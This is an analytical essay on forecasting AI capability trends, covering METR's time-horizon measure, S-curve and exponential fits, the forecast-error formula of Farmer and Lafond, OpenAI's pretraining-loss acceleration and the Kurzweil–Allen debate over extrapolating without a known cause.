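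A 50 percent horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time on average, but its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in each group could get much more out of the system than they would expect from the 50 percent figure alone.

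### Equal multiples of time, unequal steps in ability

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the pattern of successes and failures, and allowed the relation between difficulty and human time to curve to fit the data.

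The relation was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task was only slightly harder for AI systems than a 2-minute one. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

The new curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's kind of formula did, on all twelve measures the statisticians used. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The old and new curves almost coincide for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth itself.

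Their method also gives each system an ability score that doesn't refer to human time. After simple rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks, with somewhat misleading units.

That matters for forecasting because people want to forecast the units themselves. A forecaster who predicts that AI will complete month-long tasks by a given year needs to know how much harder those tasks are than week-long ones. If difficulty barely rises over that range, the horizon will jump with little gain in ability, but if it rises steeply, the horizon will stall while the systems keep improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the next stretch will be as straight as the last.

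Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. The two statisticians note that METR found a low correlation between human time and difficulty for questions about videos, and that another team found a similar result for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In their own tests, the statisticians assume that METR's tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing across tasks, but many critics doubt these assumptions.

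Some statistical choices matter less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task length at eight hours would lower the 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent. If the horizon doubles every four months, that reduction equals less than a month of progress.

### Scores that stop at 100 percent

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, so scores cannot exceed 100%. Because of this limit, scores must eventually level off into an S-curve, even if ability keeps growing.

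A benchmark score can speed up and then level off even when the underlying improvement is steady. If a system's odds of answering each question correctly start at 1 to 64, its score starts at about 1.5 percent. If those odds then double every few months, the score reaches 11 percent after three doublings, 50 percent after six, 89 percent after nine and 98.5 percent after twelve. The gains grow over the first six doublings and shrink over the last six, so someone who saw only one half of this history would think progress was either speeding up or running out.

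Sceptics can make this mistake as easily as enthusiasts. Modis cites the share of Americans online levelling off at 72 percent as evidence that the internet rush had ended. But that share can't pass 100 percent however much more people do online, so its levelling off is weak evidence about the growth of the technology.

The time horizon has no upper limit in principle, but METR estimates it from a limited set of tasks. Once a system succeeds on most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50 percent. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. A month later, METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

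The uncertainty became very large. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Those limits are more than three and a half doublings apart, or over a year of progress at one doubling every four months. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

Adding longer tasks, as METR did in November, raises the ceiling, but the new tasks must measure the same ability as the old ones for the curve to continue. Another remedy is to combine many benchmarks on one open-ended scale, as the research organisation Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index, but the units of that scale have no everyday meaning.

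### From computing power to economic change

Forecasts of transformative change, meaning change at least as large as the industrial revolution, connect several quantities in a chain. More computing power produces higher measured ability, which lets AI do more useful work, which changes the economy. Each quantity can grow at its own rate, so a doubling time measured at one end of the chain may not apply at the other.

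Lanier objected that computers were getting bigger and faster without computer science necessarily improving at the same pace. Kurzweil answered that software productivity was also growing exponentially, doubling about every six years, compared with about every year for the price-performance of processors. At those rates, what a dollar of hardware can do would grow 4,096-fold in twelve years and software productivity only fourfold, a roughly thousandfold difference between two exponential trends.

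The step from measured ability to useful work is harder to quantify. METR explains why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. Task lengths are based on the times of people who, like new hires, don't know the project, so an experienced employee may do the same work much faster. The tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole.

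The November update included some of this messier work. In one test, AI systems had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This weakens a forecast more if the gap between tests and real work is growing than if it is constant. Suppose AI could handle real tasks only one thirty-second as long as METR's test tasks, and both lengths doubled every four months. Real work would then lag the chart by five doublings, or 20 months, and a forecaster can correct for a constant lag. If the length of real tasks AI can handle doubles more slowly, the lag keeps growing.

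Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is growing. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which show much shorter horizons than the benchmark does. At 80 percent reliability, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have if it had followed METR's extended trend. Four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, but this is the right kind of evidence, and a few more years of it could settle the question.

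A similar gap appeared inside Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there and concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, staff had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, but both figures could be true if the staff's estimate applied to only some of their work. Someone who does half of a job 12 times faster and the other half at the old speed finishes the whole job about 1.8 times faster.

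More useful work does not guarantee a transformed society either. Lanier recalls that Time magazine predicted in 1966 that by 2000 automation would free every American from working for a living, and that each would receive a middle-class income in the post every month. Lanier says technology and productivity kept growing exponentially, but people still had to work. The possible reasons he gives include the unequal distribution of wealth, public rejection of nuclear energy and a work ethic entrenched in law and habit, none of which appears on a productivity chart. Kurzweil answered that one magazine's mistake does not discredit all forecasting from trends. He is right, but a forecaster can evidently predict exponential growth correctly and still be wrong about how it will change society.

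If AI's economic effects look small today, forecasters can reasonably reply that such effects lag behind capability. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their largest productivity gains from electricity in the 1920s, after owners had redesigned them around small electric motors. Firms have had far less time to adapt to AI. A system that can do a week's work has been on sale for only months, and if the horizon doubles every four months, the systems of a year earlier could manage only an eighth as much. Today's productivity figures therefore mostly reflect AI weaker than the newest system on METR's chart.

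Forecasters can use this reply to excuse any disappointing figure unless they say how long the lag should be and where the effects should appear first. Software companies are the obvious place to look, because their work most resembles METR's tasks. If output per worker climbs there well before it climbs elsewhere, the lag is a good explanation for small effects elsewhere. But task length was a poor proxy for economic value if output per worker at software companies stays flat for years while the time horizon keeps doubling.

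## How far a trend can be extended

Even a trend in a well-chosen measure can be extended too far. A thirty-year forecast will usually miss by more than a five-year one, and how much more depends on how noisy the trend is and how many years of data the forecaster has. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out this relationship for production costs and checked it against the histories of 53 technologies.

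### How errors grow

A common way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through costs on a logarithmic chart and treat each year's departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assume that departures last. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average change per year) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year's change starts from the current cost. A shortage that raises the cost by 10 percent therefore raises every later expected cost by 10 percent.

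To make a forecast, they take the average yearly change over the past m years and continue it for τ years from the latest cost. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and since each has a variance of K², τ years of them have a variance of τK². The forecaster has also estimated the drift from only m noisy changes, which gives the estimate a variance of K²/m. Continuing that mistaken rate for τ years adds τ²K²/m. Adding the two and dividing by K² gives the normalised squared error:

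(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The fraction at the front accounts for the forecaster also having to estimate K. It equals 2 when m is 5 and 1.12 when m is 20.

Once the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, the τ²/m term is larger than the τ term. The τ²/m term comes from getting the rate wrong, the mistake that most undermines Kurzweil's later dates, and the formula shows how large the resulting error is likely to be.

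The price of transistors has a drift of −0.50 a year (a fall of about 39 percent) and noise of 0.24. With 20 years of data, the normalised squared error of a ten-year forecast is 19/17 × (10 + 100/20), or 16.8. Multiplying its square root, 4.1, by the noise gives a typical error of 0.98 in the logarithm of the price, or a factor of about 2.7 in the price itself. Over those ten years, the expected price falls about 150-fold. Since the logarithm falls by 0.50 a year, an error of 0.98 amounts to about two years of progress.

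For a thirty-year forecast, the normalised squared error is 19/17 × (30 + 900/20), or 83.8. If the trend persists, the forecast will typically be off by a factor of 9, or 4.4 years of progress, against an expected gain of about 3 million-fold. This result is a challenge to the view that long-range extrapolation is hopeless.

Transistors are unusually steady, though. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier, with the noise, K, equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement. By that rule, a technology improving as fast as transistors would have noise of 0.40, and a thirty-year forecast would typically be wrong by 7.3 years of progress. Solar modules have a drift of −0.10 and noise of 0.15. With 20 years of data, a thirty-year forecast of their price would typically be wrong by almost 14 years of progress.

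### What the hindcasts tested

A hindcast tests a forecasting method by forecasting a past period using only earlier data. For each technology, Farmer and Lafond started from every year they could, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts for technologies as different as acrylic fibre, Japanese beer, hard drives and DNA sequencing.

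The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. The reason appears to be autocorrelation, which here means that a better-than-average year tends to follow another one. When Farmer and Lafond added autocorrelation to the model, its predictions matched the observed errors well. This raises the typical error for transistors from a factor of 2.7 to 3.7 at ten years, and from 9 to about 20 at thirty. A factor of 20 is equivalent to six years of progress.

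Forecast errors shrank as the period used to fit the drift grew from 4 yearly changes to 16, roughly as expected if each technology's rate were stable. This is a reason to keep old data even when the last few years look different.

Kurzweil's 2005 formula overstated the growth of computing per dollar by a factor of about 20 over 18 years. If computing per dollar were as noisy as transistor prices, the typical error over that period would be a factor of about 7, after allowing for autocorrelation. On a logarithmic scale, his error was about one and a half times the typical one, which is poor but not extremely unusual. Farmer and Lafond found some evidence that forecasts of more than 11 years also overstated progress, although few of their records were long enough to test this.

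The error formula estimates only how wrong a forecast will be if the same process continues. Some of the 53 histories contained lasting changes of rate, and the hindcast errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond judge that such changes were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. But their main tests stopped at 20 years, and in 2005 Kurzweil's date of 2045 was 40 years away. Removing that limit barely changed their results, though only a few technologies had records long enough to test longer forecasts. They also mention studies which found that computers had improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Those findings support Kurzweil's claim of acceleration and suggest that a constant rate is a reasonable approximation for 50 years at most.

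The hindcasts probably understate the errors for a young technology, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies for showing no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, American maize and nuclear electricity. Dropping them makes sense in a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster in 1956, when the first commercial nuclear power station opened, couldn't have known that nuclear power would be among the 13. For several decades, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. This matters much less for computing, where prices have been falling for a century.

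Where the method applies, it gives probabilities as well as a trend line, so anyone can score its forecasts against the outcome. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of data to calculate a chance of about 5 percent that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Costs may also depend on cumulative production rather than time. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast while production grows exponentially, but they diverge when its growth changes. Suppose cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, and cumulative production has been doubling every two years but now takes four. Moore's law still gives a 20 percent fall every two years, while Wright's law gives one every four. Farmer and Lafond report that an earlier study of nearly the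 same data found the two laws about equally accurate.

### Exponential or S-curve

These calculations all assume that the trend is exponential. If it is an S-curve, the forecast can be off by far more, and an exponential may still fit the past data well.

Forecasters now face this problem with METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025, METR compared three curves for systems released since 2019: a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. The exponential fitted much better than the other two, with a doubling time of about seven months. METR projected that within five years, AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. It rejected an S-curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, and because small differences in early data can produce very different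 estimates of where growth levels off.

The second reason is stronger than the first. If an exponential has value E, and the S-curve that starts out along it has ceiling L, the S-curve's value is E/(1 + E/L). When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11 percent above it. Even at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the exponential is only twice as high. METR's uncertainty about a single system can be much larger than a factor of two. So a steady exponential up to now is decent evidence against a ceiling just above today's systems, but very weak evidence against one at ten times their level.

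In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the slowdown might already have begun. They fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025.

They got this result largely because they fitted the curve to raw minutes, whereas METR fits to logarithms. If a curve puts GPT-4's 4-minute horizon at 12 minutes, it is wrong by a factor of three but adds only 64 (8²) to the sum of squared errors. Putting GPT-5's 137-minute horizon at 125 minutes is an error of 9 percent, but it adds 144 (12²). A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few systems and hardly at all on the first five years. From late 2024 to late 2025, the horizons happened to rise in nearly a straight line when plotted in minutes, as the middle of an S-curve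 does.

The S-curve fits far better when errors are measured in minutes, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR wasn't trying to minimise errors in minutes, and Ge and colleagues themselves call such comparisons unfair. Measuring errors on a logarithmic scale seems better here, because METR's uncertainty grows with the horizon. An error of 12 minutes would be enormous for GPT-4 but trivial for a system with a horizon of 12 hours.

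Ge and colleagues also give a reason to expect a plateau. They model a system's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the training that teaches it to reason step by step. They then prove a theorem about the product of any number of identical S-curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced in time.

The theorem is easiest to follow through growth rates, which add when quantities multiply. If three components all grow exponentially at first, their product grows at three times the rate of one component. When the first component levels off, the product's growth rate falls to about twice that of one component. It falls to about the rate of one component when the second levels off, and to almost nothing when the third does. After the last inflection point, the product is always within a factor of four of its ceiling.

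On a logarithmic chart, this product is a curve that keeps bending downwards. It stays close to a straight line only if new components appear as old ones run out, which Kurzweil says happens with successive technologies in computing. The theorem shows that growth stops if the supply of components stops, but a forecaster can't use it to predict whether the supply will stop. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave it to others to judge whether another breakthrough as big as reasoning is coming.

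They also concede that continued exponential growth is plausible, and say they want to show how fragile the forecasts are, not to make a rival one. They scored every curve on the same data they had used to fit it, and their two-component model has more parameters than METR's exponential, which makes a close fit easier. They say their assumption that the components multiply needs much more testing.

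### How the two fits did

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so the fit from February implies a maximum horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's estimates for the leading systems on either side of June 2025: 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4, released in July. If the halfway point lies between these estimates, the ceiling is about three to four hours.

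Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was already above this ceiling when Ge and colleagues posted their paper, although the model was not among their 15 systems. METR put that horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for it. The table compares these results with the S-curve's ceiling and with a trend that doubles every seven months from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025.

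| Systems | Seven-month doubling | S-curve | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | about 3 hours | under 4 hours | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 hours | under 4 hours | about 12 hours |
| Best systems, November 2026 | about 10 hours | under 4 hours | about 40 hours (a working week) |

By November 2026, both fits were too low, the exponential by a factor of about four, or two doublings, and the S-curve by a factor of at least ten. On METR's later set of tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 is closer to three hours. Using that estimate would raise the exponential's figures by about a third, but they would still be too low. Estimates for single systems are noisy, but even the bottom of METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, about 5 hours, is above the S-curve's ceiling.

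The two-component model's forecast lasted longer. It stays close to METR's line until July 2026, when a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of about 7 hours. In this model the reasoning component is halfway to its ceiling in June 2026, so the horizon can roughly double once more, to perhaps 14 hours. The best systems now measure well above that too. METR added new tasks for its November update, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that abilities are "getting harder to measure". Still, the measurements would have to be almost three times the true values for the forecast to be right.

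These results rule out a plateau at a few hours, but not a later one at a month or a year. Anyone who now fits an S-curve with a higher ceiling should say what the ceiling is and when growth will visibly slow, so that others can check the forecast against the next year of data.

### Trends that stall

A structural break is a lasting change in a trend's rate, either up or down. The speed of airliners is a clear example of a trend that stopped. The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at nearly 600. Speed had tripled in 22 years, doubling about every 14 years. At that rate, airliners would now fly at about 18,000 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a satellite in low orbit, but today's airliners are slightly slower than the 707.

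The break in the trend was harder to recognise at the time. By 1970, airliner speeds had not risen for twelve years and were about 45 percent below the old trend line. But Concorde had first flown in 1969, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected speeds to catch up. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but hardly any airline could make money from it. A chart of the fastest airliner in service would have shown the trend resuming in 1976, even though nearly all passengers were still flying at 1958 speeds.

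### Trends that speed up

The newest possible break in the other direction comes from pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 on part of the company's code that had been kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37 percent for the correct token. GPT-4 had about 0.91, or 40 percent. The model that first got OpenAI major results in mathematics had about 0.76, or 47 percent.

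Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Leaving out an internal OpenAI model, they found a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast.

Over the period covered by the first of these two lines, the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (March 2023) and then barely moved. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, GPT-4o and o1 both had losses of about 0.904, and o3, released in April 2025, had 0.902. Much of the contrast at the break is therefore between fast progress and almost none.

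This pattern would also fit a delayed catch-up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to AI automating the work, although it says that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. If the catch-up explanation is right, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is used up, but the fast rate could continue or increase if automation becomes the main cause.

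The forecast depends heavily on which of these explanations one accepts. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69 would take a little over five months at the new rate and more than three years at the old one. The loss has fallen by an average of about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, including the stall, and at that rate the same drop would take about a year and a half.

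In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the data, and that the curve may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the comparison with GPT-4 but would not by itself produce a break in 2026. Loss also has a floor, because nobody can predict code perfectly, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. As models approach the floor, the curve will flatten even if they keep becoming more capable.

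### Checking a break against other measures

A break in one measure may not appear in others. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training where models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which has its own version of Epoch AI's index of capabilities. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, but IT之家 gives their scores as 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them but scored only 137. Someone who had watched only the loss between 2023 and 2025 would have reported a stall during a period of rapid progress.

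Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of capability show no break to match the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Whether or not that is right, the acceleration in loss gives no reason to expect capabilities to improve seven times faster.

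The speed-up that came with reasoning models has broader support. Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of capability using cross-validation, which scores each curve on data left out of the fitting. This is a much fairer test than scoring curves on the data used to fit them. Progress on three of the four measures sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, with a one-off jump followed by a steeper trend. The fourth measure, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Companies have not been training models for these conditions.

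A one-off jump brings every forecast date forward by the same amount, whereas a steeper trend brings later dates forward by more. The two are hard to tell apart until several more systems have come out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, describes this ambiguity in Anthropic's recent progress. The company's public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards, but adding its unreleased models gives a rate about 1.9 times the earlier one.

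Combining several companies' results can also obscure a change in the trend. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a comment thread begun in 2024) separates scores on Epoch AI's index by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. On this reading, Anthropic adopted large-scale training for reasoning a year later than OpenAI and got the same benefit. A forecaster who counted two doublings of the industry's rate would expect progress four times as fast as before, even though each company's rate had doubled only once.

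### Widening the range and moving the date

A forecaster should widen the range around a date, without moving the date itself, when the forecast covers more years than the data. METR's record covers about seven years, and 2045 is 19 years away. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, the τ²/m term would be 361/7, or about 52, compared with 19 for the τ term, so most of the error would come from not knowing the rate. The formula is for costs, but the same lesson should apply to any noisy trend. A forecaster should also widen the range when two curves fit the past about equally well but lead to very different futures, or when a possible break in the trend rests on a few points from one company.

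The central estimate should move when results keep missing the forecast in the same direction, especially if they fall outside a range the forecaster stated in advance. By this test, a seven-month doubling time is now too long, because the leading systems since late 2025 have been above its trend line. Progress on most of Epoch AI's measures also sped up after reasoning models arrived. Going from a 40-hour task to a month of work (about 167 hours) takes about two doublings, which would be about 14 months at the old rate but about seven at the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's latest results. A forecaster should now put more weight on the shorter figure, but allow that part of the recent gain may have been a one-off jump.

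Sceptics should follow the same rule. One flat year in a noisy trend is weak evidence of a plateau, as the stall in OpenAI's loss shows. But by 1990 airliner speeds had made no lasting progress for three decades, and anyone still forecasting orbital speeds for airliners should have moved their central estimate to "no change" long before.

The evidence often justifies both a wider range and a new central estimate. Before OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend, a forecaster would have expected the fall from 0.76 to 0.69 to take a little over three years. Suppose the forecaster now gives a 40 percent chance to the new rate, 40 percent to the average rate since GPT-4 and 20 percent to the old rate. The central estimate moves to about a year and a half, and the range runs from five months to more than three years. If the loss is still near 0.76 in the middle of 2027, the forecast based on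 the new rate will have failed, and the forecaster should move most of its 40 percent to the two slower rates.

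## Whether a trend needs a known cause

OpenAI's loss could keep falling at its new rate for years or return to a slower one, depending on why the decline sped up. A forecast has mechanistic support if it comes with an explanation of what causes the trend, why the trend should continue, and what would stop it. Critics of Kurzweil often complain that he extends a trend line without giving such an explanation.

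The complaint that a trend has no known cause can mean three things. The critic may want a cause for the past trend, a reason for the trend to continue, or a known route to the result at the end of it. A forecaster can have any one of these without the others. Doctors know why a child has grown six centimetres a year since the age of five, and for the same reasons they expect the growth to stop in the late teens. People had excellent reason to expect the sun to rise each morning thousands of years before anyone knew why it does. In 1961 American engineers knew roughly how to put people on the Moon, although there was no trend in Moon landings to extend.

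In its shortest form, the objection runs like this:

1. A curve alone gives no reason to expect a trend to continue.
2. Forecasters like Kurzweil offer only a curve.
3. So there is no good reason to believe their forecasts.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Neither is quite true as stated, but most of the critics had better arguments than this one.

### What the critics said was missing

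In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann calls the line leading to the Singularity a "simple-minded extrapolation of an existing pattern". One of his examples is the brain–machine interface, which lets people control a computer with signals from their brains. People could send 2 bits a minute this way in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, in 2006. Enthusiasts concluded that the devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that sending the bits takes great concentration, and that nobody could remove this limit without knowing much more about how particular thoughts relate to processes in the brain.

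Two measurements are also far too few to extrapolate from. A straight line through them gives about 170 bits a minute in 2020, and an exponential gives about 1.4 million. Still, the enthusiasts were not far off. In 2023, two American teams reported brain implants that turned paralysed people's attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of conversation. The engineers got around Nordmann's limit without learning to read thoughts. The implants pick up signals from areas of the brain involved in speaking, and trained neural networks turn those signals into words.

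Paul Allen and Mark Greaves made a more careful case in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), published in MIT Technology Review. They wrote that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a claim that past rates of progress predict future ones, not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't". They also argued that hardware trends don't measure progress in software. Faster computers only run existing software faster, while human-level AI would need much cleverer software. In their view, nobody could write it without first reaching a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.

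They expected that understanding to come slowly because of the complexity brake. As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Brain science also advances irregularly, with long stretches of laboratory work between unpredictable insights.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* reconstructs the argument around three possible routes to the software: understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of them was likely to succeed by 2045. Even a perfect brain scan, for example, would be little use to someone who did not know how the scanned parts behave.

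David Chalmers, a philosopher who takes the idea of a Singularity seriously, also wrote in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that the biggest obstacle to human-level AI was finding the right algorithms. He thought nobody had come close, so hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, but put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

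Chalmers also described a route to human-level AI that doesn't depend on extending a trend. He argued that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and that a close enough simulation would behave as intelligently as a person. If this argument works, human-level AI is possible and perhaps likely within centuries. But it gives no way to choose between 2029 and 2150, because that requires some measure of how fast people are progressing toward such a simulation.

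### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil answered Allen a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen did not seem to have read his 2005 book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints passages from both sides.

Allen remarked that such laws work until they don't. Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused a single technology with the trend in computing as a whole. Engineers in the 1950s improved computers by shrinking vacuum tubes. That method did reach its limit, but the pressure to find a replacement grew as the limit approached.

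A company has a lot to gain from the next technology when the current one reaches its limits, which is a real reason for a trend to continue. But this applies only while customers want more of the same thing. Readers of LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* discussed the speed record for piloted aircraft, which dates from 1976. Satellites replaced the Blackbird, the spy plane that set the record, so the new technology gave the customer what it wanted even though aircraft speeds stopped rising.

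Kurzweil's other reason is that better tools help people build still better ones. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Half a century later, as Kurzweil describes it, designers chose the high-level features of a new computer, and software worked out twelve levels of detail below them.

Kurzweil also argued that a whole can be predictable even when its parts are not. A gas follows simple laws, although nobody can predict where a single molecule will go. He thinks that many unpredictable research projects add up to a predictable trend in the same way.

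The statistics support him only in part. Suppose that n projects progress at rates with standard deviation σ. If their successes are independent, the average rate has a standard deviation of σ/√n, which for 10,000 projects is a hundredth of σ. But if every pair of projects has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average is:

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the projects have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their average progress stays above about 0.32σ however many projects there are, where σ is the standard deviation for a single project. Chip projects depend on the same physics, the same few equipment makers and many of the same customers, so one obstacle can slow them all.

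Kurzweil responded to the complexity brake by arguing that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but by his estimate the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information for it. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. This doesn't show that the brain is easy to understand, since a small amount of design information can produce very complicated results. But Kurzweil added that learning supplies much more information, in AI systems as well as in brains. Later language models support this point, because the program that trains a model is tiny compared with the model itself, and nobody has to work out the model's contents in advance.

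### Forecasting without knowing the cause

Gases are also a counterexample to the first premise. Robert Boyle published his law relating a gas's pressure and volume in 1662, and people used it successfully for nearly two centuries before physicists established that moving molecules explain it. Farmer and Lafond likewise forecast the costs of dozens of technologies with useful accuracy from past costs alone.

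A long record is itself some evidence that a trend will continue. Suppose that a trend has the same unknown chance of ending each year, and that every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand. If the trend has already lasted n years, the probability that it will last k more is:

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

Computing per dollar has grown exponentially for about a century, so the formula gives a probability of 101/120, or 84 percent, that this growth will continue for another 19 years, until 2045. METR's record of time horizons covers only about seven years, so the probability for the same period is 8/27, or 30 percent. These are starting estimates for someone who knows nothing else about the two trends, and knowing what causes the trends can raise or lower them substantially.

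Knowing the causes also helps a forecaster predict where a trend will fail. Boyle's law becomes inaccurate at high pressure because gas molecules take up space and attract one another. Someone with only Boyle's measurements, and no molecular theory, would have learned of the inaccuracy only after making wrong predictions.

World population shows how badly a forecast can fail when it extends a curve without considering the causes of growth. A famous model from 1960 projected that continued hyperbolic growth would lead to an infinite population on 13 November 2026. The world's population that day was a little over 8 billion. The philosopher David Thorstad uses the model in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) to warn that rapid growth often slows. Anyone who looked at births and deaths separately had a better basis for a forecast, because birth rates had already fallen in the countries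 that industrialised first.

Sometimes, though, ignoring a trend is the larger mistake. When the Human Genome Project began, critics pointed out that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speeds of the time. As Kurzweil often recalls, scientists finished it slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule because sequencing kept getting faster.

### What has kept Moore's law going

The causes of Moore's law are fairly well known. Chip makers shrink transistors, so each one costs less and uses less energy. Customers then buy more chips, and the sales pay for research into the next round of shrinking. The companies also adopted the law as a shared target, as Nordmann notes, and spent vast sums to meet it.

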